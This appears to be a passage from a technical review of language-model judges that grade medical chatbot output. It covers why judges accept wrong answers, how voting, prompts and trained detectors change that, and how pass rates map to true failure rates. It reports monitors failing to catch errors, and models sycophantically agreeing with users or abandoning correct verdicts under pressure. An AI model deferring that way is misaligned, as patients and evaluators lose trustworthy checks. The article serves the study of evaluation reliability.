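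The clearest evidence comes from following one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, through several studies. It was the judge in the perioperative study, and Sun and colleagues had also tested it on computer-using agents.

| What Gemini 2.5 Flash judged | TPR | TNR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to surgical patients, with approved guidance | 94.6% | 90.2% |
| Computer tasks, all runs | 95.5% | 74.0% |
| Computer tasks, hard runs | 90.7% | 30.8% |

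The model accepted a nearly constant share of valid output, but the share of wrong output it rejected ranged from 31% to 90%. It was also the lenient judge of crisis conversations in Keeman and Keeman's study. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 missed 92% of the hallucinated mental-health replies, but on the South African jury it scored diagnoses lower than the specialists did and made severe-risk errors in only 3.2% of the dangerous cases.

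The task, the prompt, the reference material and the type of error all changed at once, so these comparisons can't identify the cause. They do rule out the idea that a judge is equally lenient on every task.

Strictness still varies by model. GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers very differently with the same rubric. Rouillard and colleagues also cite a study by Williams and colleagues on answers for health workers in Rwanda, where some judges were consistently too critical and others too lenient. In every row of the table, the share of wrong output that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted was larger than the share of valid output it rejected. The setup determined whether this leniency was a minor flaw or let most of the errors through. A TNR from a published study therefore applies only to the model, prompt, reference material and kind of error tested, and a developer who changes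 any of these has to measure it again.

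## Why do judges accept plausible wrong answers?

The best-measured cause is that judges lack the knowledge to recognize the error. A judge tends to accept an error that it would make itself, and language models make many of the same errors. But judges have also approved wrong diagnoses when the prompt contained the correct one, so missing knowledge can't be the whole cause. Researchers have suggested that judges mistake good writing for correctness, prefer text written by models, defer to whoever makes a claim, and pass anything they have no clear reason to reject. There is less evidence for these explanations, and little of it comes from medicine.

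### Errors the judge would make itself

Without a reference answer, a judge can only check a claim against its own knowledge. In the simplest case, the judge answers the question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. Its false acceptance rate is then

false acceptance rate = A × S,

where A is the share of the model's wrong answers that fall on questions the judge also gets wrong, and S is the share of those on which the two wrong answers are the same.

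Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covers 71 models and 14,042 questions, wrong answers matched 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. In the second, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

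If a judge misses half of the questions that the graded model misses, and the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge would accept about 30% of the model's wrong answers. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would accept about 17%.

Kim and colleagues also simulated this kind of judging by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The simulated judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were mistaken. A judge that errs only from ignorance should therefore reject many good answers as well as accept bad ones. The judges in Jain and colleagues' Python study mostly accepted more than 96% of valid comments, so they must also have accepted much that they could neither confirm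 nor refute.

Newer judges make fewer errors, but their errors are more correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges picked the better of two responses to general prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56 (confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68), where 0 means they erred independently and 1 means they always erred together. Any two of them erred on the same pair of responses 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation was 0.21 for ten weaker judges, made up of five small open-weight models with two prompts each.

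Shared errors reduce what agreement between judges is worth. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence about an error rate as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

judges. That comes to 3.5 for the ten weaker judges and 1.4 for the three frontier ones.

Some of the frontier judges' shared errors may actually be mistakes in the reference labels. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge also made independent mistakes on 4% of the pairs, every judge would appear about 92% accurate, and their errors would have a correlation of about 0.46 without any common blind spot. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing labels made little difference to the figure for the ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels would hardly matter.

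It isn't clear why models share errors. Similar training data is an obvious possible cause. Hossain and colleagues tested another, training on preferences between responses. When they trained three small models this way, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so preference training alone probably doesn't explain the frontier judges' result.

A judge can also pass its errors on directly if a developer uses its verdicts to train another model. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports that, in 814 training runs with small models, the trained model memorised a wrong answer the judge had rewarded, though only for that one question. If the developer later tested the model with the same judge and questions, the judge would probably approve those errors again.

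Automated judges can share errors that make them too strict rather than too lenient. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with a cheaper, faster kind of automated judge and found that the two made many of the same mistakes, but both scored work lower than human raters did. Possible causes include shared training, an overly literal reading of the rubric and a tendency to avoid top marks, but the paper's data could not separate them.

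A reference answer gives a judge some of the knowledge it lacks. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites a study by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala in which judges without a reference answer tended to give wrong answers too much credit. But one of the judges that Ajmal M. and colleagues tested approved most of the wrong diagnoses even though it had the correct ones.

### Good writing taken for correctness

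A wrong answer can be clear, well organised and confident, and a judge that treats these qualities as signs of correctness will accept it. Li and colleagues list overvaluing fluent but weak reasoning as one of the biases that medical judges may have.

Ajmal M. and colleagues show that good writing is a poor guide to a correct diagnosis. On the case reports with the fewest clues, the experts' average score for diagnostic precision fell to 0.453, while GPT-4o-mini's score for communication was still 0.881. The correlation between the two scores was 0.482, so clearer answers were more often right, but many clear answers were wrong. The prompt may have widened the gap. GPT-4o-mini received an instruction to act as a senior diagnostician and an example of fluent reasoning to follow, while the other model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, received neither.

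Both scores come from human experts, so they do not show that good writing influenced the judges. Ajmal M. and colleagues infer that it did from individual verdicts, such as GPT-4o-mini's approval of nearly all the weak differential reasoning. But another of their results suggests a different cause, because the DeepSeek judge approved every output that the experts had failed for communication. A judge swayed by good writing should have been harder on those outputs, since the experts thought they were badly written.

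A better test changes the writing and leaves the content alone. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. The benchmark starts with pairs of responses in which people preferred one. A model rewrites both, giving the worse response a feature such as a citation and removing that feature from the better one. A second model then checks that the better response is still better. In the paper's example, one answer correctly gives 0.9 as greater than 0.11, and the other cites an invented book for the opposite claim.

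The table shows how many of a judge's originally correct choices became wrong after the change. The last row also includes changes that did not affect the writing, such as swapping the order of the responses.

| What the worse response gained | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 11.2% | 30.5% | 36.2% | 66.0% |
| Attractive formatting | 22.1% | 13.7% | 42.2% | 41.1% |
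| A confident tone | 5.9% | 10.3% | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| Citations or authorities | 3.1% | 5.6% | 20.9% | 28.2% |
| Specific details | 1.7% | 5.6% | 15.9% | 45.5% |
| Agreement with the user | 8.1% | 14.8% | 27.6% | 39.7% |
| **All 12 biases** | 10.2% | 12.3% | 26.9% | 35.2% |

Surface features clearly influenced the weaker judges. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, much of the 10.2% may be ordinary inconsistency. After the changes, 384 of its correct choices became wrong, but 291 of its wrong choices became correct, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points, compared with about 22 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

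A feature that decides a close choice between two responses may not be enough to make a judge accept an answer it would otherwise reject, so these percentages are not false acceptance rates.

Judges may also approve bad reasoning because they lack the ability to detect its flaws, rather than because they prefer its style. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, list 12 biases of judges, including "fallacy oversight", in which the judge ignores errors in the reasoning and considers only the final result. Zhou and colleagues object that failing to spot a fallacy reflects a lack of knowledge or reasoning skill, whereas bias is a response to something irrelevant, such as bold type. If they are right, GPT-4o-mini's approval of weak differential reasoning may have little to do with how well the text was written.

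### A preference for text written by models

Judges might favour phrasing typical of language models, whoever wrote it. Pakull and colleagues tested this with 35 pairs of German discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model, and showed the judges each pair in both orders. When a judge's verdict changed with the order, it moved towards the model's summary more often than towards the human one. The odds ratios ranged from 2.6 for gpt-oss-120b to 13.8 for MedGemma, whose verdict moved towards the model's summary in 32% of cases and towards the human one in 2%.

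Pakull and colleagues suggest that all six judges favour surface features common in model-written text, but they did not test this by changing those features. They reject self-recognition as the main cause. One of the judges, a large Qwen model, had written the model summaries, but other judges moved towards those summaries more often than it did.

However, the odds ratios may mostly measure position bias. When swapping the order of the summaries changes the verdict, each summary has won once, so the direction of the change depends on which order is treated as the starting point. If the human summary comes first in that order, a judge that always picks the first text will always appear to switch from the human summary to the model's.

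MedGemma's results fit this explanation. It agreed with the clinicians' majority 54% of the time when the human summary came first and 30% when it came second. Averaging the two orders cancels out any preference for the summary shown first and gives 42%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The clinicians preferred the human summaries in 84.6% of comparisons. MedGemma clearly didn't share that preference, but these figures suggest at most a mild preference for the model-written summaries.

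Even a strong preference of this kind would explain only part of agreeableness bias. In a chatbot evaluation, a model writes nearly all the answers, so the preference would raise the scores of right and wrong answers alike. This would explain why the judge passes more answers overall, but not why it has trouble telling good ones from bad ones.

### Deference to a speaker

Developers often train chat models on people's ratings of their responses, and people tend to like being agreed with. A model trained this way could learn to agree with users and then, when used as a judge, also agree with the claims it is meant to check.

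Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *From Fact to Judgment*, tested whether attributing an answer to a speaker changes a model's verdict on it. They used 790 TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions, such as whether humans landed on the moon in 1969. The model judged a right and a wrong answer to each question in two forms. The first was a statement that the answer was correct. The second, called the Conversational Judgment Task, was a two-line dialogue in which one speaker asked the question and another answered it, and the model judged whether the second speaker was correct.

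The table gives each model's TPR and TNR for both forms.

| Judge | TPR, bare claim | TPR, speaker | TNR, bare claim | TNR, speaker | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.2% | 75.1% | 80.3% | 67.3% | Agreement |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6% | 75.4% | 90.4% | 78.5% | Agreement |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% | 64.4% | Agreement |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0% | 37.0% | 79.7% | 77.8% | Almost none |
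| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% | 25.7% | 83.5% | 85.5% | Criticism |

Three of the five models became more likely to agree when a speaker made the claim, and Llama 3.1 8B became somewhat more critical. The speaker changed the models' tendency to accept an answer much more than their ability to judge it. GPT-4o-mini's P_c (TPR + TNR − 1) was 0.41 for bare claims and 0.42 for claims made by a speaker, and Gemma's stayed at about 0.49. In Thakur and colleagues' terms, GPT-4o-mini's P_+, its tendency to answer "correct" when it isn't applying the criterion, rose from 0.33 to 0.57.

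The shift towards agreement did not always make a model lenient. Mistral was so strict about bare claims that the dialogue only brought it close to neutral, with a P_+ of 0.47. Every model rejected more wrong answers than the typical judge in the Python study.

The two forms also differ in wording. A bare claim presents an answer as "the correct answer", which a model might reject because the answer is incomplete or imprecise. The model may apply a looser standard to the claim that a speaker is correct. Some of the shift could therefore come from the wording and not from deference.

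Rabbani and colleagues also told the models that their correct verdicts were wrong and that they should think again. Accuracy fell sharply with both forms of the task, although the models had received no new evidence. This shows that they easily change correct verdicts under pressure from the person prompting them. In a chatbot evaluation, the pressure usually comes from the patient in the transcript and is aimed at the chatbot, so the judge may respond to it differently.

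In a related test, Zhou and colleagues told judges that most people preferred the worse of two responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then abandoned 19.5% of its correct choices, and o4-mini abandoned 8.8%.

None of these tests shows that models learn deference in training, because none compares the same model before and after training. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) comes closer, reporting that training for warmth also makes models more sycophantic. But that result concerns the models' own answers to questions, not their judgments of other models' answers.

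### Passing anything that gives no reason to object

A judge may need a specific reason to reject an answer and pass everything else. When most answers are right, this is a sensible way to achieve high accuracy. Suppose that 7.5% of answers are wrong and that one answer contains a warning sign three times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. The probability that this answer is wrong is

(0.075 × 3) / (0.075 × 3 + 0.925) = 0.20.

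Passing the answer is still more likely to be correct, because rejecting it would improve accuracy only if the sign were more than 12 times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones. A clinic would want a much lower threshold, because a missed bleed does more harm than a false alarm, but the judge isn't told this if it is only asked whether the answer is good. A default to "pass" could arise this way, but the calculation is not evidence that judges actually work like this.

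If vague criteria make judges pass errors, clearer ones should help. Pakull and colleagues report that when detailed rules were added to the prompt, four of the six judges caught a larger share of the harmful errors in the German patient letters, with gains of 7.5 to 10.2 percentage points, while MedGemma's share fell by 9.8 points. The large Qwen model also raised many false alarms with the rules, which may have made it more likely to object without making it better at recognising errors.

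Missing information is even harder for a judge to detect, because there is no false sentence to quote. But this doesn't always make judges lenient. Hussain and colleagues' judges flagged many complete replies as incomplete. A judge that cannot identify the important omission may pass the answer or flag something trivial, and the wording of the criterion probably influences which it does.

JudgeBiasBench can't settle this question. Its judges must choose one of two responses, so they can't accept both. Its rewriting is also meant to preserve each response's content, so it doesn't test omissions.

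### Which causes would make conversations harder to judge?

If judges accept wrong answers out of deference, or because it is hard to notice what is missing, they should be more lenient about conversations than about single answers. A conversation has speakers to agree with, and dangerous advice can appear apart from the fact that makes it dangerous. The format should make no difference if judges lack the relevant facts, or if they prefer model-written text, since a model writes the chatbot's replies in both cases. Good writing could matter more in conversations if it includes kindness. Keeman and Keeman's judges, for example, overrated warm replies to people in crisis.

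An experiment could use the invented warfarin conversation to separate these causes. The patient claims that her normal blood test rules out bleeding, and the chatbot agrees. Researchers would first ask the judge whether the claim is true, without showing it the conversation. If the judge labels the claim true, missing medical knowledge is enough to explain why it passes the chatbot's reply. If it labels the claim false but accepts it from the chatbot, something else is responsible.

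The researchers would then change one feature at a time:

- **Deference.** The chatbot makes the claim on its own in one version and agrees with the patient in another. If the judge accepts the claim more often when the patient has made it first, deference to the patient is a likely cause.
- **Writing.** A clinician writes a plain version and a polished version of the reply, and a model rewrites the plain one in its own style without changing the medical content.
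- **Distance.** The patient mentions warfarin either just before she asks about ibuprofen or several messages earlier, in conversations of equal length.
- **Criteria.** For the reply that leaves out emergency care, the judge answers either "Is this reply safe?" or "Does this reply tell the patient to get emergency care?" If it gets only the specific question right, it can notice the omission but does not look for it when the criterion is vague.

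The experiment would need many such cases, with a sound version of every faulty reply, as in Ghafouri's study. In Rabbani and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers when a speaker was present. If they had tested only wrong answers, the model would have seemed to get worse at judging.

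## Can judges be made to reject more wrong answers?

Yes, but most of the remedies researchers have tested also make judges reject more valid answers, and some have little other effect. Any judge will catch more errors if it rejects more answers. Suppose a developer takes the judge from the earlier example, with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, and rejects a random tenth of the answers it accepts. The TNR rises to 32.5%, although the judge is no better at recognising errors, and the TPR falls to 86.4%. Among 1,000 answers, 75 of them wrong, the developer catches about 6 more errors and rejects about 89 more valid answers.

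A remedy helps a judge tell right answers from wrong ones only if it catches more wrong answers at the same false-alarm rate. AUC is the best guide to this because it doesn't change when a developer picks a stricter cut-off. If a study reports only one detection rate and one false-alarm rate, the remedy should at least beat rejecting answers at random.

### Voting

The simplest remedy is to ask several judges and combine their verdicts. Take three judges with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% that make their mistakes independently. Under majority rule, they reject a wrong answer if at least two of them object, which happens with probability

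3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 15.6%.

If a single objection is enough, a wrong answer passes only when all three judges accept it, so they catch

1 − 0.75³ = 57.8%.

The last two columns below apply these rules to the same 1,000 answers.

| Rule | TNR | TPR | Wrong answers caught | Valid answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | 25% | 96% | 19 of 75 | 37 of 925 |
| Majority of three | 15.6% | 99.5% | 12 of 75 | 4 of 925 |
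| Veto by any of three | 57.8% | 88.5% | 43 of 75 | 107 of 925 |

A majority vote among these judges catches fewer errors than a single judge does, because most of them tend to accept wrong answers and voting strengthens that tendency. The same thing happened in Ghafouri's study of simulated health records, where judges caught 49% of misreported values on average but only 35% by majority vote.

The veto works better than rejecting more answers at random. If a developer used one judge and also rejected answers at random until the TPR fell to 88.5%, the TNR would reach only 31%. But about seven in ten of the veto's rejections are mistaken, so someone has to recheck the rejected answers.

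### Why real juries gain less

The calculation assumes that judges make mistakes independently, but real judges make many of the same mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' Python study, about a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 judges, compared with about 2% if their mistakes had been independent.

The table compares the results of two veto rules from that study with the results independent judges would have achieved if each had a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%.

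| Objections needed to reject | TNR, independent | TNR, actual | TPR, independent | TPR, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 14 | 98% | 71% to 74% | 56% | at least 58% |
| 4 of 14 | 48% | 30.9% | 99.8% | 95.5% |

Letting any judge veto a comment would have rejected most of the invalid comments, but also up to 42% of the valid ones. The 42% is an upper limit because it includes comments on which a judge gave no usable verdict. Jain and colleagues recommend the second rule, which they call a minority veto. Its TNR is 30.9%, compared with 19.2% for a simple majority.

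The minority veto was also less affected by missing verdicts. The majority rule accepted a comment only if eight judges called it valid, so a missing verdict counted against the comment. The majority rule's estimates of a model's share of valid feedback were off by up to 14.8 percentage points before the researchers repaired the data and up to 4.8 points afterwards. The minority veto's estimates were off by up to 4.4 points before the repairs and up to 2.8 points afterwards.

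The veto does not solve agreeableness bias, because it still passes 69% of the invalid comments despite an error of only 2.8 points. At its error rates, it would accept 52 wrong answers and reject 42 valid ones among the 1,000 answers. These mistakes nearly cancel out, so the estimated share of valid answers is 93.5%, close to the true 92.5%. The veto is therefore useful for estimating how good a system is, but much less useful for stopping a particular wrong answer.

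The minority veto distinguishes valid from invalid comments a little better than a typical judge in the study, which caught fewer than 25% of the invalid comments while rejecting valid ones about as often as the veto did. Choosing a better judge may help more. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% of the invalid comments and accepted 83.8% of the valid ones. The veto would catch about 39% of the invalid comments if a developer added random rejections until it also accepted 83.8% of the valid ones.

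The rule also needs expert labels. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four objections from 14 judges by comparing thresholds on human-labelled feedback, and they state that a developer would need a calibration set to do the same. A different task or set of judges could need a different threshold.

### Juries on clinical text

In the German hospital audit, Pakull and colleagues combined gpt-oss-120b, Magistral-Small and the large Qwen model by majority vote. They found no measurable gain over single judges and concluded that the extra computation was not justified. They did not test a veto, so the result doesn't rule out juries in general.

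Averaging scores has a related weakness, because one very lenient judge can raise the result. When Keeman and Keeman averaged their three judges' scores for crisis handling, the result was 0.26 points higher than the psychologist's, although the GPT and Claude judges both scored lower than he did. For the user who was holding blades, the chatbot's crisis handling averaged above 3 out of 5, even though its reply never mentioned emergency help.

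Keeman and Keeman call averaging unsafe for this reason, but their results are mixed. On the safety of advice, the average agreed with the psychologist slightly better than any single judge (an ICC of 0.53, compared with 0.46 to 0.49). Averaging helps when judges err in different directions, but on crisis handling only Gemini was lenient, and the GPT judge alone agreed with the psychologist better than the average did (0.71 compared with 0.47). That comparison rests on only about 11 replies.

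### Rules and examples in the prompt

Pakull and colleagues tested two additions to a basic prompt, the detailed rules that human raters had studied before they began and a set of example judgments. Both had mixed effects on how many harmful errors the judges caught in letters to cancer patients.

The rules helped four of the six judges but made MedGemma worse. The examples gave one mid-sized Qwen model the largest improvement, 16.7 percentage points, but made the large Qwen model 14.8 points worse. The large model caught about 80% of the errors with the basic prompt, 90% with rules and 65% with examples. A developer could not have guessed from one model's results which addition would help another.

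The judge that reached 90% also raised false alarms on an estimated third of the sound sections, so the rules may mainly have made it more likely to object. The rules also made all six judges' scores less accurate on the hospital summaries, which they rated for quality from 1 to 5. Pakull and colleagues suggest that written rules override a model's existing interpretation of a word such as "accurate", while examples refine it. That might explain the scores on the summaries, but it doesn't fit the results on the letters well, because the rules helped most judges there.

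DeLucia and colleagues' study of incomplete answers shows more clearly what a stricter prompt does, because it reports AUC. Their longer prompts included three or ten clinician-labelled examples, along with instructions to search for missing warnings and reason in four steps, so the examples alone may not explain any difference. The table shows the results on the HealthBench answers with the shorter and longer prompts. The false alarm rate, the share of complete answers flagged, follows from the published precision and recall.

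| Judge and scale | Incomplete answers flagged | Complete answers flagged | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3-70B, three-point | 4% → 47% | 1% → 28% | 0.53 → 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, five-point | 27% → 68% | 9% → 47% | 0.65 → 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini, three-point | 39% → 57% | 16% → 42% | 0.64 → 0.58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, five-point | 68% → 84% | 37% → 66% | 0.66 → 0.62 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B, five-point | 11% → 54% | 7% → 40% | 0.53 → 0.59 |

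Every judge caught many more incomplete answers but also raised many more false alarms. For Llama with the five-point scale, AUC hardly changed, so the longer prompt led it to reject more answers without making it better at separating incomplete answers from complete ones. GPT-5 Mini's AUC fell on both scales. The judges that started near chance improved somewhat, perhaps because they had been giving almost every answer the same score, which made it hard to rank the answers.

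The judges' explanations also changed. With the short prompt and the three-point scale, 77.0% of the explanations for wrongly accepted answers did not mention the omission counted in the reference labels. With the longer prompt, this share fell to 49.9%, while the share that mentioned the omission but treated it as minor rose by 27.3 percentage points. The longer prompt evidently helped judges notice omissions but not judge how much they mattered. In the warfarin conversation, such a judge might note that the chatbot never mentions emergency care and still pass the reply.

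A judge can also get substantially better at telling the two kinds of reply apart without catching many more hallucinations. Hussain and colleagues used a program to rewrite their hallucination prompt over 50 rounds, keeping the versions that worked best. AUC rose from 0.629 to 0.757, but the judge still caught only 33% of the hallucinations, up from 28%. With the better ranking, a looser cut-off might catch more errors, if the developer has labelled replies on which to choose one.

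### Detectors built with experts' guidance

Hussain and colleagues also tried replacing the judge's single verdict with many narrower ones. Instead of asking whether a mental-health reply contains a hallucination, their system asks a language model for ratings on 15 features, which the researchers designed with clinical experts. The features fall into five groups:

- contradictions between the reply's statements
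- people, drugs or organisations that may not exist
- factual claims that conflict with established knowledge
- hedging and overconfident language
- relevance, tone and professional conduct

A conventional machine-learning classifier then learns from human-labelled replies how to weigh the ratings. The idea is that a language model can rate hedging from 1 to 10 more reliably than it can apply an unstated clinical standard.

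The study reports an F1 of 0.717 for hallucinations and 0.637 for omissions on the new dataset. F1 is calculated from precision and recall, which is the TNR here:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For hallucinations, precision was 76.7% and recall 67.3%. The judges had caught at most 15%, so this looks like a dramatic improvement.

The paper's precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with each other only if about half of the test replies contained a hallucination, although the paper presents the errors as realistically rare. On such a test set, a detector that flagged every reply would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667. That F1 is not far below the hallucination detector's and is above the omission detector's.

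In the full dataset, only 87 of the 4,418 replies (1.97%) are hallucinated. The hallucination detector wrongly flagged about a fifth of the sound replies in the test. If it performed the same way on the full dataset, it would catch about 59 of the hallucinated replies but also flag nearly 900 sound ones, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct. The omission detector wrongly flagged about a third of the complete replies in the test, and about 7% of its flags would be correct in the full dataset. A clinic might accept that many false alarms to catch dangerous advice, but it would need staff to read the flagged replies.

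AUC is a fairer measure of what the features added. By that measure, the detector got better at recognising hallucinations but hardly any better at recognising omissions. For hallucinations, the judge's score alone had an AUC of 0.644, and adding the other features raised it to 0.708. Some combinations of language model and classifier reached about 0.8. For omissions, the added features raised the AUC only from 0.658 to 0.674.

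It is less clear that the experts' guidance was responsible. The simple classifier described earlier, which used only surface features of the text, had an F1 of 0.661. The difference between that and 0.717 is smaller than the variation between test rounds for many of the detectors. Another version, which gave a classifier only the length of the reply and Llama 3.3-70B's estimate of the probability of a hallucination, had an F1 of 0.727. The labelled replies used to train all these classifiers may have mattered more than the list of features.

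A test with a jury of three models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, supports this. Their majority vote on the same kind of replies had an F1 of 0.370. Flagging replies at a lower combined probability of 0.3 raised the F1 to 0.556, and training a classifier on the jury's scores raised it to 0.729. The scores therefore contained information about errors in the replies that was lost in the majority vote.

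The trained detector also misses some hallucinations. It flagged the chatbot that introduced itself as a licensed professional, which the judge had passed. But when another chatbot suggested that a distressed user talk to a "mental health professional (like me)", the detector put the probability of a hallucination at 0.05%. Hussain and colleagues think it missed this case because the reply combined a low score from the judge with the hedging language natural in a sensitive reply.

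### Medical training and training to judge

The medically trained judges tested so far have not recognised more medical errors than other judges, although their medical knowledge should help. MedGemma caught the smallest share of harmful errors in Pakull and colleagues' audit, 13% with the detailed rules and about 23% without them. In CLExEval, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B approved every failure for which it gave a usable score.

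DeLucia and colleagues' results allow the closest comparison, because OpenBioLLM-70B is a Llama model with further medical training. With the short prompt and five-point scale, it flagged 11% of the incomplete answers and 7% of the complete ones. The general-purpose Llama flagged 27% and 9%, so it caught more than twice as many incomplete answers with nearly the same false alarm rate. Part of the difference may be because the general-purpose model is based on a newer version of Llama.

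These results show that a model's TNR has to be measured even if the model is labeled as medical. They don't show that medical training makes a judge worse, because the medical models were mostly small or old. Pakull and colleagues note that results from one such model can't separate the effect of medical data from the effects of size and other training.

Training a model to judge looks more promising. Keeman and Keeman trained Gemma-4 26B, an open-weight model from Google, to reproduce a weighted blend of their three judges' scores. A psychologist's ratings guided the weights, so that on empathy, for example, Claude counted for 60% and Gemini for 15%. After training, the model's agreement with the blend rose from an ICC of 0.64 to 0.75 on the overall score, and from a kappa of 0.65 to 0.82 on whether a user was in crisis. It caught 92% of the crises and tended towards false alarms. Its scores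 for advice and boundaries became slightly less accurate.

Training made an earlier version of the judge stricter but not more accurate. Failures were rare in the training data, so Keeman and Keeman showed the model each one three times. Because 92% of the failures involved advice or boundaries, the model learned to mark responses down indiscriminately on those two criteria. Its agreement with the blend on advice fell to an ICC of 0.135. When the researchers repeated only the rarer kinds of failure, agreement rose to 0.33 on advice and from 0.55 to 0.735 on boundaries.

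Because the blend consists of other judges' scores, and one psychologist influenced the weights, better agreement with the blend is weak evidence of better agreement with clinicians. The trained judge could also learn errors that all three original judges made, such as overrating empty warmth.

### Checking claims one at a time

A judge that reads a whole reply can overlook one false sentence among many true ones. Claim-by-claim checking makes the judge's task smaller by splitting the reply into separate statements. The judge compares each one with the transcript, the patient's record or a medical reference.

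A judge can agree with clinicians often and still have a low TNR. Pakull and colleagues cite *Verifying Facts in Patient Care Documents Generated by Large Language Models Using Electronic Health Records* (Chung and colleagues, 2026), in which an automated checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. But if 93% of the statements were supported by the record, a checker that approved every statement would score about as well.

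False alarms also accumulate. If a checker wrongly flags a share *f* of true statements, independently of one another, the probability that it flags at least one of *k* true statements is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If a checker wrongly flags 2% of sound statements, it would flag 26% of entirely sound replies that contain 15 statements. At 4%, it would flag 46%. Flagging a reply for any one statement is like letting any judge on a jury veto an answer, and it also leads to more sound answers being rejected. A developer could ignore replies with only one flag, but a reply whose only error was an invented allergy would then get through.

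The benefit probably depends on giving the checker something to check against. For one of their features, Hussain and colleagues had a model list the people, drugs and organisations in a reply and rate how likely each was to be invented, without looking anything up. They report that this feature alone had a higher F1 than the judge's overall hallucination score (0.581 compared with 0.484) and conclude that explicit checking gives a stronger signal. But its AUC was only 0.519, barely better than chance, compared with 0.644 for the judge's score. The feature had the higher F1 because it flagged more replies.

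Ghafouri's judges, by contrast, caught more errors and raised far fewer false alarms when given the health record and the agent's actions. The study did not split the output into claims, so it supports giving judges evidence but does not test claim-by-claim checking.

Checking the claims in a reply can't reveal what it leaves out, but a judge can look for omissions using a checklist of points that a good answer should contain. DeLucia and colleagues had models write such checklists for the MedExpert questions and then check the answers against them point by point. Llama 3.3-70B flagged 57% of the incomplete answers and about 57% of the complete ones. Across the judges, about four in five false alarms were over missing information that was useful but not essential. A checklist helps only if its author knows which points matter, and the models didn't know this for the MedExpert questions.

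## Can a lenient judge certify that a medical system is safe enough?

A lenient judge's verdicts aren't enough to certify a medical system as safe, because the judge passes nearly the same share of answers whether the system is good or poor. Statistical corrections can recover the true failure rate, but they all depend on answers labelled by experts. With a judge as lenient as those in the Python study, almost all the information about the failure rate comes from those labels.

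Certifying a system means showing, with a stated level of confidence, that its failure rate is below a preset limit. Suppose a clinic requires 95% confidence that a chatbot's answers are wrong less than 1% of the time. The chatbot qualifies if experts check 299 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, because a chatbot that was wrong at least 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 299 right. A language-model judge could replace the experts only if the failure rate could be determined from its verdicts.

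### What a pass rate reveals

Let *g* be the true share of valid answers. A judge passes valid answers at its TPR and wrong answers at its false acceptance rate, so its overall pass rate is

*p* = *g* × TPR + (1 − *g*) × (1 − TNR).

For the judge in the earlier example, with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, a chatbot with 92.5% valid answers gets a pass rate of

0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.75 = 94.4%.

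If the chatbot gets much worse and only 80% of its answers are valid, the pass rate is

0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 91.8%.

The number of wrong answers per 1,000 has risen from 75 to 200, but the pass rate has fallen by only 2.6 points. Rearranging the equation shows why:

*p* = (1 − TNR) + *g* × (TPR + TNR − 1) = 0.75 + 0.21 × *g*.

Each percentage point of real accuracy raises the pass rate by about a fifth of a point. The judge would pass 96% of a perfect chatbot's answers, and would still pass 85.5% if the chatbot were wrong half the time.

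Chance can easily hide such small differences. If the judge reads 1,000 answers, its pass rate has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, which corresponds to almost 7 points of real quality. Judging 100,000 answers would reduce the margin in real quality to 0.7 points at little cost. But the developer can only convert a pass rate into a failure rate if they know the judge's TPR and TNR.

### Working back to the true rate

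Solving the equation for *g* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

*g* = (*p* + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. With the unrounded pass rate of 94.425%, it recovers the right answer:

(0.94425 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 92.5%.

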